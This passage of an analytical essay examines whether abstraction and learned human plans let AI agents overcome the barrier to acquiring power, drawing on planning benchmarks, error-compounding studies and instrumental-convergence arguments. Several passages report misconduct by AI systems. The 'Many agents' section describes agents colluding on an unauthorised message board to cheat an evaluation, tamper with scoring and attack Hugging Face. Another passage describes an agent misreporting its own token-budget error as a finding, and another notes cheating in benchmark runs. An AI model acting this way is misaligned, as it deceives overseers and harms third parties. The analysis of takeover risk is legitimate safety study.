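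A drop in performance when names are scrambled does not prove that a model was only retrieving plans, since people would probably make more mistakes too if they had to "feast" one object from another. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) scrambles the names of objects but keeps those of actions, on the grounds that renaming actions would test symbol manipulation rather than planning in natural language.

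An agent that relies on retrieval can still make long plans. Korf's program solved Rubik's Cube by looking up stored sequences, and SHOP looked up methods that experts had written. A model that retrieves a workable plan avoids most of the search, so the sceptical account of early language models gives the barrier argument little support. That account matters more when no stored plan fits the agent's situation. The latest models' results with random strings suggest that they can work out a plan from the rules in such cases, but the tests gave them a complete and correct list of rules, as planning competitions do.

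### Where inherited concepts fit badly

Human concepts suit human bodies, speeds and institutions. Ahn and colleagues note that a language model asked how a robot would fetch an apple might suggest buying one at a nearby shop. The step "open a bank account" requires a legal person who can prove their identity. A weekly progress meeting suits people whose work takes days, but an agent that finishes the same work in minutes would waste most of the week on that schedule.

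Written accounts also leave out what readers already know. In an earlier study that Huang and colleagues cite, people wrote step-by-step programs for the simulated household, and only 64% of a sample contained all the necessary steps. Some judges in Huang and colleagues' own experiment accepted plans that were missing obvious steps, presumably because they filled these in without noticing. The missing knowledge is harder to recover in a skill such as negotiation, where an experienced person may be unable to explain how she knew when to stop talking.

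People are less likely to write about their failures than their successes. Suppose 1,000 founders try a risky way of finding customers, and 100 succeed. If half of those who succeed write about it, but only 2% of those who fail do, there will be 50 accounts of success and 18 of failure. A reader who relied on these accounts would put the chance of success at 74% instead of 10%. A model trained on them could learn the right steps but badly overestimate how often they work. It would need results from its own attempts, or systematic records, to correct the estimate.

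Familiar concepts can also hide alternatives. In his summary of *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah notes that people are nearly always in the middle of some deeply nested plan, and that many actions never occur to them. For example, he was not considering whether to become a fireman while writing the summary. This saves a great deal of thought, but an agent that adopts people's plans may also overlook the options they never considered.

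When a situation has no name yet, an agent can often describe it by combining old words, much as people called the first cars "horseless carriages". If the old words leave out something important, the agent has to find a new abstraction, with all the effort that involves. It must also recognise that the old words don't fit, which may be difficult if a familiar plan seems to work for the first few steps.

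### Steps for gaining influence

Ordinary text such as histories, biographies and business news describes how people and organisations gained influence by raising money, forming alliances and winning over officials. A model that learns from such text how to run a bakery or a charity also learns these steps. Developers could not easily leave them out, because even a charity has to raise money and persuade officials.

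Russell expects general-purpose AI systems to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills. Such a system would begin with a short list of steps to consider, as the founder did. It would not have to discover that alliances are useful, or search through primitive actions to find out how to form one.

The written record is probably less reliable here than for household tasks, since people who gain influence often have reasons to hide or embellish how they did it. The success of many steps also depends on who takes them. An official may listen to someone she has known for 20 years and ignore the same words from a stranger. Other people can read the same books, so they have developed defences, such as audits and competition law, against well-known ways of gaining influence.

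## How reliably AI agents carry out long decomposed tasks

An agent that knows the usual steps for hiring an engineer or winning over an official still has to carry them out, and a mistake at one step can ruin the rest. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $q$, and any failure ruins the task, then the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$.

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, it needs a success rate of about 99.93% per step.

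An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. The same drop takes 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Faster hardware, by contrast, barely increases how far ahead a blind search can look.

### Checks between steps

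The end of each abstract step is a natural place for an agent to check its work. For example, after buying cinema tickets, it can look for the confirmation before planning the journey. If something has gone wrong, it can go back to the last point where everything was in order and try again. The table shows the average number of steps an agent performs to complete a 1,000-step task if each step succeeds 99% of the time, its checks are perfect, and it can always go back.

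| When the agent checks | Average number of steps performed |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 23 million |
| After every 100 steps | 2,700 |
| After every step | 1,010 |

Real checks miss some errors. If the agent checks after every step but catches only nine errors in ten, it finishes without a hidden mistake about 36% of the time, however often it retries. It needs better checks to raise that rate.

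Some steps also can't be repeated. The founder can rewrite a pitch as often as she likes before a meeting, but she can't undo a bad one once an investor has heard it. An agent trying to gain power in secret would have the same problem, because people who had caught it once would watch for a second attempt.

### Carrying out a plan that people supply

The formula $q^n$ assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that for many language models it does. To test execution separately from planning, they gave each model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

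All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. These models had to answer without reasoning first.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was. Even models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the record was correct, became less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

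Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Deleting the earlier answers helped the other models, but telling them to check their work only partly solved the problem.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models could handle at most six words. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would imply about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

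These were 2025 models, and the task was much simpler than real work, where an agent may have to choose among many actions at each step. But it was harsher than real work in one way, because the scoring gave no credit to a model that made a mistake and then corrected it.

### A million moves without a mistake

An agent can also avoid the influence of its earlier errors if it never sees them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to solve a 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi, the earlier example of planning. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Earlier language models had reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

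The MAKER system gives each move to a fresh copy of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The copy receives the general strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the resulting arrangement, and MAKER passes both to the next copy.

Several copies work on each move independently, and MAKER accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability $q$ and all the wrong copies agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

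$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}.$$

Meyerson and colleagues used $k = 3$. If a copy makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, a wrong move wins about one vote in a billion, and the system has a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. The full run had no errors. With $k = 4$, the system could make about a billion moves with the same 99.9% chance of avoiding errors.

Voting works this well only because the units are so small. In Sinha and colleagues' single-turn test, where each answer covered many steps, majority voting made models only slightly more reliable. When an answer contains many moves, few copies get all of them right, so a correct answer rarely gets enough votes. Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that, at 99% accuracy per move, voting only once every 1,000 moves would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting on every move.

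Voting also fails if the copies tend to make the same mistake. MAKER therefore discards any response that is very long or in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) were wrong about one time in ten, compared with around one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Discarding long or misformatted responses barely changed the average error rate, but it greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some moves were still unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

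People supplied most of the decomposition. They wrote the strategy into every prompt, made each step a single move, and chose what information to give each copy. Language models most often produce this same strategy when they aren't given one, so a model might have supplied it. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide the problem and vote on the divisions, with promising results. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way, or would take too much computation to divide.

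Voting helps only if each copy is also more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. This is reasonable to expect in a disk puzzle, but less so when the founder asks which of two investors will keep his word. If each copy has a 40% chance of picking the right investor, voting with $k = 3$ lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing tasks into tiny steps could make AI systems safer, since people can restrict and inspect an agent that has only one small job. But this isolation could also remove a safeguard, because an agent that sees only one harmless-looking step cannot object to the plan it belongs to.

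### Tests that combine planning and execution

Sinha and colleagues' test and the MAKER experiment measure execution, because people supplied the plan. PlanBench's block-stacking problems measure planning, because the model only has to write a plan, which a program then checks. In most realistic tests an agent has to both plan and execute, so it could fail because the plan was bad, because it made a mistake in carrying out the plan, or because it didn't notice that something had gone wrong.

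The best-known measure of this combined ability comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the agent is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks, runs each agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the experts' times. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

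GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, measured by METR in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same page gives METR's estimate that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the tasks as nearly saturated. The measure is therefore of limited use for the stronger models released since.

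The estimates also depend on how METR analyses its data. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher than published, though the right increase could be anywhere between zero and 50%. Cheating is also a problem. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes.

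The formula $q^n$ does not fit these results very well. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips at a steady rate, tasks of similar length would all have similar success rates. Much of the difficulty seems specific to particular tasks, and retrying does not help with the ones an agent always fails.

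A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let 18 models do machine-learning research for up to eight days at a time. The company points out that an agent doing this work quickly finds out whether a change has helped. METR notes that its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score.

Agents do much worse on whole projects for clients. The Remote Labor Index tests them on freelance jobs such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released.

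A long strategic task also requires an agent to learn from its own results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in 2026 with *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game in which players build their own decks. Each agent plays eight games to learn and two for a score, and has to take its own notes. The cards allow 32 broad types of deck, but Epoch AI found that every model used one type in at least half of its learning games, and some used no other. Newer models did not explore more widely.

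Agents also struggled when Epoch AI gave them an explicit strategy guide, which suggests that they had trouble applying a strategy as well as finding one. But a guide leaves many decisions to the player, so this result isolates execution less cleanly than Sinha and colleagues' test does.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which was not enough for Epoch to accept the work without revision. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

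An unnoticed mistake can make an agent's conclusion wrong even if every later step is correct. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checks and retries help little if the agent doing the checking does not recognise such a mistake.

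Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

### Many agents without a common plan

A long project can begin without a long plan, as an incident at OpenAI showed in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

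Nobody designed the project as a whole. Greenblatt (2026) reports that one agent started the board and more than 50 others posted on it within a few hours. Agents built on one another's discoveries for days. The first agent passed its work to another with a larger budget, which then directed a significant part of the cheating effort. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest.

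In a group like this, the agents need to find only the next useful step, and only one of them has to succeed, because it can then tell the others. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that step, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it is about 70%. The barrier argument leaves out this possibility because it is about a single planner that has to find the whole sequence.

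The incident was not a controlled test, so it cannot separate planning from execution or show how often agents would organise themselves this way. The agents' aims were also fairly narrow. They most often joined the attack to learn how the evaluation was scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring.

When the agents shared their work, they spread mistakes as well as discoveries. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, and put a great deal of effort into making their cheating look legitimate.

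## Whether abstraction removes the barrier to acquiring power

AI agents can complete many tasks that would take a person a day, and human writing contains names and instructions for much larger steps. Whether this lets a limited planner find a route to power depends on how well plans for gaining power meet the conditions under which hierarchical planning reduces search. The gaps between abstract steps must be short, the steps must not interfere much with one another, and enough abstract plans must have a detailed version that works. The same steps must also recur often enough to justify the effort of learning them. Plans for modest gains, such as more customers or a seat on a committee, meet these conditions far better than plans to control an industry or a country.

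### Short gaps

Suppose a plan takes four years, or about 1,000 working days. If each step divides into four smaller ones, five rounds of division turn it into tasks of about a day each. With ten options for each smaller step, the agent has 10,000 combinations to consider at each division. The hierarchy contains 341 divisions, so the agent considers about 3.4 million combinations.

A real agent could not judge these combinations at a billion a second. If a language model needed a minute of reasoning for each one, a single copy would take six and a half years, and 1,000 copies would take less than two and a half days.

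These figures assume that the agent knows how to divide every step. Many people have worked out how to open a second shop, but nobody has a tested method for replacing a country's currency with their own. If the agent doesn't know how to divide one 16-day stage and must build it directly from day-long tasks, that stage has $10^{16}$ possible sequences, about three billion times as many as the rest of the plan. A single unfamiliar stage can bring the barrier back, and the most ambitious plans probably contain several.

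### Steps that draw on the same resources

*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies interacting steps in a harmless setting, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. Players make six kinds of decision, from research to diplomacy and war, which all draw on what their cities produce. Late in the game, there can be $10^{166}$ possible combinations of actions, too many for any agent to search one by one.

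The SAGA system uses a language model to set goals every six turns, or immediately in an emergency. It also writes separate plans for different areas and passes them to controllers that choose the individual moves. If an enemy army approaches, the military plan changes while the cities keep building what they had started. Agents that wrote one plan for everything tended to overreact to threats and neglect construction. After 150 turns, SAGA had an average of 16.3 buildings, while none of the five comparison agents averaged more than 7.5. Without its six-turn goals, SAGA often abandoned research partway and averaged 5.9 technologies instead of 13.4.

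Separate plans can therefore limit the damage when steps share a budget. But SAGA outscored the two strongest alternatives overall by a margin small enough to be chance, and people had written strategic advice into its instructions. An agent seeking influence would also rely on its reputation at every step, and one broken promise could undo several steps.

### Opponents who respond

In Bacchus and Yang's model, each abstract plan has a fixed chance of having a working refinement. If other people would lose from the plan, that chance also depends on how they respond.

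An opponent can exploit an agent's abstraction. The full game of poker, for example, is too large to solve exactly, so a program may group similar hands and consider only a few bet sizes. It then has to play every hand in a group the same way, and *Abstraction Agent* (2026) notes that a poor grouping makes the resulting strategy easier to exploit.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured this weakness in a version of poker where players can bet any amount. They built an opponent that has access to the program's strategy and searches a short way ahead for the best reply. The programs that grouped hands lost more than three big blinds a hand on average against their worst-case opponent (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets), while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Programs could avoid grouping hands only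 by considering very few bet sizes, and then an opponent could beat them with other sizes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes this to translation, in which the program has to treat a bet that its model leaves out as one that the model includes.

Two of these programs had come second and third in that year's computer poker competition, so an abstraction can do well in ordinary play and still fail badly against an opponent who looks for what it leaves out. If the founder treats all price cuts by rivals as routine, for example, a rival can disguise an attempt to bankrupt her as a seasonal sale.

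Later programs largely overcame the problem by adding detail during play. In 2017, Libratus beat four leading poker professionals, partly by working out new replies whenever they made a bet that its original strategy didn't cover. An agent can protect itself in the same way if it notices the unexpected move and has time to think. Its opponents must also learn its strategy before they can exploit it, whereas the opponent in Lisý and Bowling's test already knew the strategy in full.

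### Steps that serve many purposes

Steps for gaining money, allies and information recur in a very wide range of tasks. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why these steps are so useful. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, each giving the probability of every possible outcome. The agent has more power when this set is larger. Free information never makes the set smaller, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power can, with some idealisation, enlarge the set in every direction, so the agent can do better at almost any goal.

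Developers therefore have good reason to train systems on these steps for ordinary work, and the effort of learning them is spread over a huge number of tasks. An agent that later wanted power for its own purposes would already know how to carry them out.

Agents can also carry lessons from one attempt to the next, at least in games. When Jin and colleagues let SAGA review each game and use its conclusions in the next, its score rose from 57 in the first game to 90 in the fifth. Two other agents with the same procedure improved from 31 to 81 and from 35 to 80, but another fell from 23 to 17. Scores varied a lot by chance, so the exact gains are uncertain.

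An agent trying to control a whole industry would not get five games. There are many records of companies growing from ten employees to a hundred, but very few of anyone gaining control of a continent's economy. If a method has worked in all five recorded attempts, its true failure rate could still be 45%, since a method that fails that often would succeed five times in a row about one time in 20. After 1,000 successes in a row, the corresponding failure rate is 0.3%. Practice at a small scale helps less if the method stops working once it attracts serious opposition.

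### Leading a trade association

An agent that wants to become the elected head of a trade association might outline four abstract steps: join a working group, win the support of the smaller members, secure a nomination and win the vote. If each step independently has a 0.5 chance of having a working refinement, the outline has a 1 in 16 chance of working.

If the agent can discover failures by thinking, this is hardly an obstacle. It might read the association's rules, find that new members cannot stand for election, and think of another way in. If it checks the steps in order and drops an outline at the first failure, it finds a working outline after checking about 30 steps on average. If the steps do not affect one another, it can replace only those that fail, which takes about eight checks.

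If the agent can discover failures only by acting, it may get a single attempt. A clumsy approach to the smaller members could alert a rival, who would warn everyone else. With one attempt, the agent's chance of success is about 6%, however fast it can think. If it can recover from one failure at each step and try something else, its chance rises to 32%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, because the agent can foresee some failures but not all. Suppose it judges in advance whether each step will work, and acts on an outline only if every step passes. The table gives its chance of success for this plan and for one with 20 steps.

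| Accuracy of the agent's judgement of each step | Plan of 4 steps | Plan of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 41% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |

If the agent can replace steps one at a time, it needs only about 40 checks to find a 20-step outline in which every step passes. More computing power would let the agent finish those checks sooner, but would raise the chances in the table only if it also improved the agent's judgement.

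### Where the difficulty moves

The example separates the two versions of the barrier argument. Abstraction is a good answer to the search version when the conditions for abstraction hold, as they often do for ordinary ways of gaining money and influence. It is a weaker answer for plans with unfamiliar stages or many interacting steps, because the agent still has to do large searches.

Abstraction answers the prediction version, which Barak and Edelman defend, only if the outcomes of abstract steps are easier to predict than the details.

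An overall outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the individual events that produce it. Suppose each of an association's 400 members will independently vote for the agent with a probability of 55%. The agent can hardly predict any single vote, but it has about a 97% chance of winning a majority.

An opponent's overall strategy may also be easier to predict than its individual moves. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) describes a program that plays a combat game and sorts strategies by a few features, such as how many workers gather resources, which units attack and whether the player is aggressive. Each strategy covers many detailed plans. A language model reads a summary of the game so far and identifies the opponent's strategy. The program then searches for the best strategy to use against it, without needing to predict each move.

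But averages are predictable only if the details vary independently. Suppose a respected member will give a speech the night before the vote, and there is an even chance that it will lower every member's probability of supporting the agent to 45%. The agent's chance of winning falls to about one half, although the agent knows as much about each voter as before. Rivals have good reason to arrange such a speech. Similarly, an opponent in the combat game who knew how the program worked could imitate one strategy and then switch to another.

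A plan to gain great power would probably face more of these shared shocks than a plan to run a shop, because it would give more people a reason to cause them. Abstraction therefore weakens the prediction version less than the search version. But the prediction version supports only the weaker conclusion that long plans are unreliable, and an agent can make them more reliable by revising them as it goes.

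### Plans that survive surprises

An agent can also prepare for events that it cannot predict. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three meanings of power. "Resource control power" is control over things that matter to humanity, such as money, energy and other people's decisions. "Goal agnostic power" is being likely to achieve one's goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know them. This is close to what Turner and colleagues measure. "Goal robust power" is being well placed to achieve one particular goal whatever happens.

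Levinstein and Rushing argue that capable agents will converge on plans that are robust to surprise, but not necessarily on money or political influence. Chess players often try to control the centre of the board without knowing how they will win, because a strong centre helps against most of what the opponent might do.

In another of their examples, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. Suppose a longer journey has 20 legs, each with a 10% chance of failing, and neither traveller can predict which legs will fail. If money solves the problem in 95% of failures, the traveller who has it completes the journey 90% of the time, compared with 12% for the traveller who doesn't.

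Finding good reserves takes the kind of reasoning that hierarchical planners use. The agent works backwards from its goal to the conditions that must hold, then breaks those into smaller ones. Levinstein and Rushing point out that buses and taxis both depend on traffic, while trains depend on the state of the track. So money for a taxi won't help in a traffic jam, and the traveller would do better to stay near a railway station.

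An agent with enough reserves does not need an accurate forecast, which partly answers Barak and Edelman. But its rivals can build up reserves too, and they can look for the conditions that all its plans depend on. Joe Carlsmith notes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that an agent may also gain power without a full plan, by repeatedly seeking slightly more money or freedom than it has.

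Robust plans need not involve taking control from people. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI system whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. It could seize the world's chip factories, but it might calculate more digits in a healthy economy that keeps inventing better chips. They estimate a 25% chance that advanced systems would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

### Having a plan and wanting to use it

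Nothing so far determines whether an agent that could gain power would try to. Carlsmith's later essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) sets out what it would take for an AI system to go rogue, his term for seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. The system must be able to plan, act consistently on its plans and consider a rogue plan. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. The rogue plan must also be better, by the system's own standards, than its other options.

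Abstraction makes planning easier, but it does not change the system's goals. A system whose only goal is to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no use for a four-year plan, however easily it could find one.

Carlsmith breaks the last condition into several parts. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how happy she is with her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. If she compares expected values, she steals only if

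$$p > \frac{N - F}{S - F}.$$

Here $p$ is her chance of success, $N$ is the value to her of staying honest and $F$ is the value of trying and failing. $S$ is the value of succeeding, after subtracting whatever she dislikes about the means. If success is worth 100 to her, failure 0 and honesty 90, she needs a 90% chance of success before trying is worthwhile. If honesty is worth only 30, she needs a 30% chance. So the same employee with the same plan might act or not, depending on how much she likes her job.

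An agent's planning ability affects its motives through $p$. Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI takeover assume a system so capable that it is almost certain to succeed and has many routes to choose from. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure and avoid any route it objected to. With abstraction, an agent can generate many outlines with little computation, but it is nearly certain to succeed only if it is also very good at judging them. In the earlier table, an agent that is right about each step 99% of the time still fails nearly one in five attempts at the 20-step plan.

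A lawful alternative may also be attractive. One commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay argued that a system could acquire wealth by selling its services, while a violent takeover would use up a lot of resources and unite others against it. Another commenter expected AI systems to see almost no value in peaceful alternatives, because their values would have so little in common with ours. Which commenter is right depends on $N$, which neither abstraction nor instrumental convergence determines.

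### What convergence predicts

Even if power is useful for most goals, ranking an agent's options by how much power they give it will not always predict what it does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of this kind can reliably predict the choices of an agent that maximises expected value when we know almost nothing about its goals.

His proof uses an example, simplified here to ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other nine with equal probability. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3 in 12, while the other nine keep a probability of 1 in 12 each. If the agent would be happy with any outcome except one, it does best to rule that one out, because the second option would leave a 1 in 12 chance of getting it. If it wants only one of the outcomes, it prefers the second option, which gives it a 25%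 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 11% under the first.

Neither option gives more power in a sense that helps us predict the choice, unless we know whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Abstract plans often involve choices like this. The founder might have to choose between insurance against losing her company and a small chance of leading the market, and we cannot predict her choice from the fact that power is useful.

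The prediction that agents will want power is stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Nearly every goal favours that, unless the agent is already content or would have to give up a lot to try. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may help us predict fairly little in a world of many strong rivals. Abstraction helps agents plan for power in almost the opposite cases. It is most reliable for modest gains, which people have made many times, and least reliable for absolute power, which has few precedents and would meet the most resistance.

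### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse. "Goal Realization" is the claim that things like power would help agents achieve many different goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents would probably seek such things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents would seek them to such a degree that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity.

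Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit are successively stronger claims. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for AI takeover support the first and perhaps the second, but do not establish the third. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

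Thorstad also questions how much Turner and colleagues' theorems show. In their examples, an agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, while an agent that keeps running can reach many states, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

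A sensible agent would presumably treat all of Dreamland as a single state. The number of states then depends on the state abstraction, so counting states is of little help in predicting what the agent will do. This objection is weaker for money, because the things money buys differ in ways that matter to most agents.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses the "wise fool" problem, which is that many arguments about takeover describe an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against doing so. That combination seems especially unlikely in an agent that learned its abstract steps from human writing, since it would have learned about theft and consent from the same texts. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

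However, an agent's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave when it has a task to finish. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face presumably also knew what a break-in was. Their behaviour is some evidence for Goal Pursuit, because they sought access that nobody had given them. It is much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because their aims were fairly narrow.
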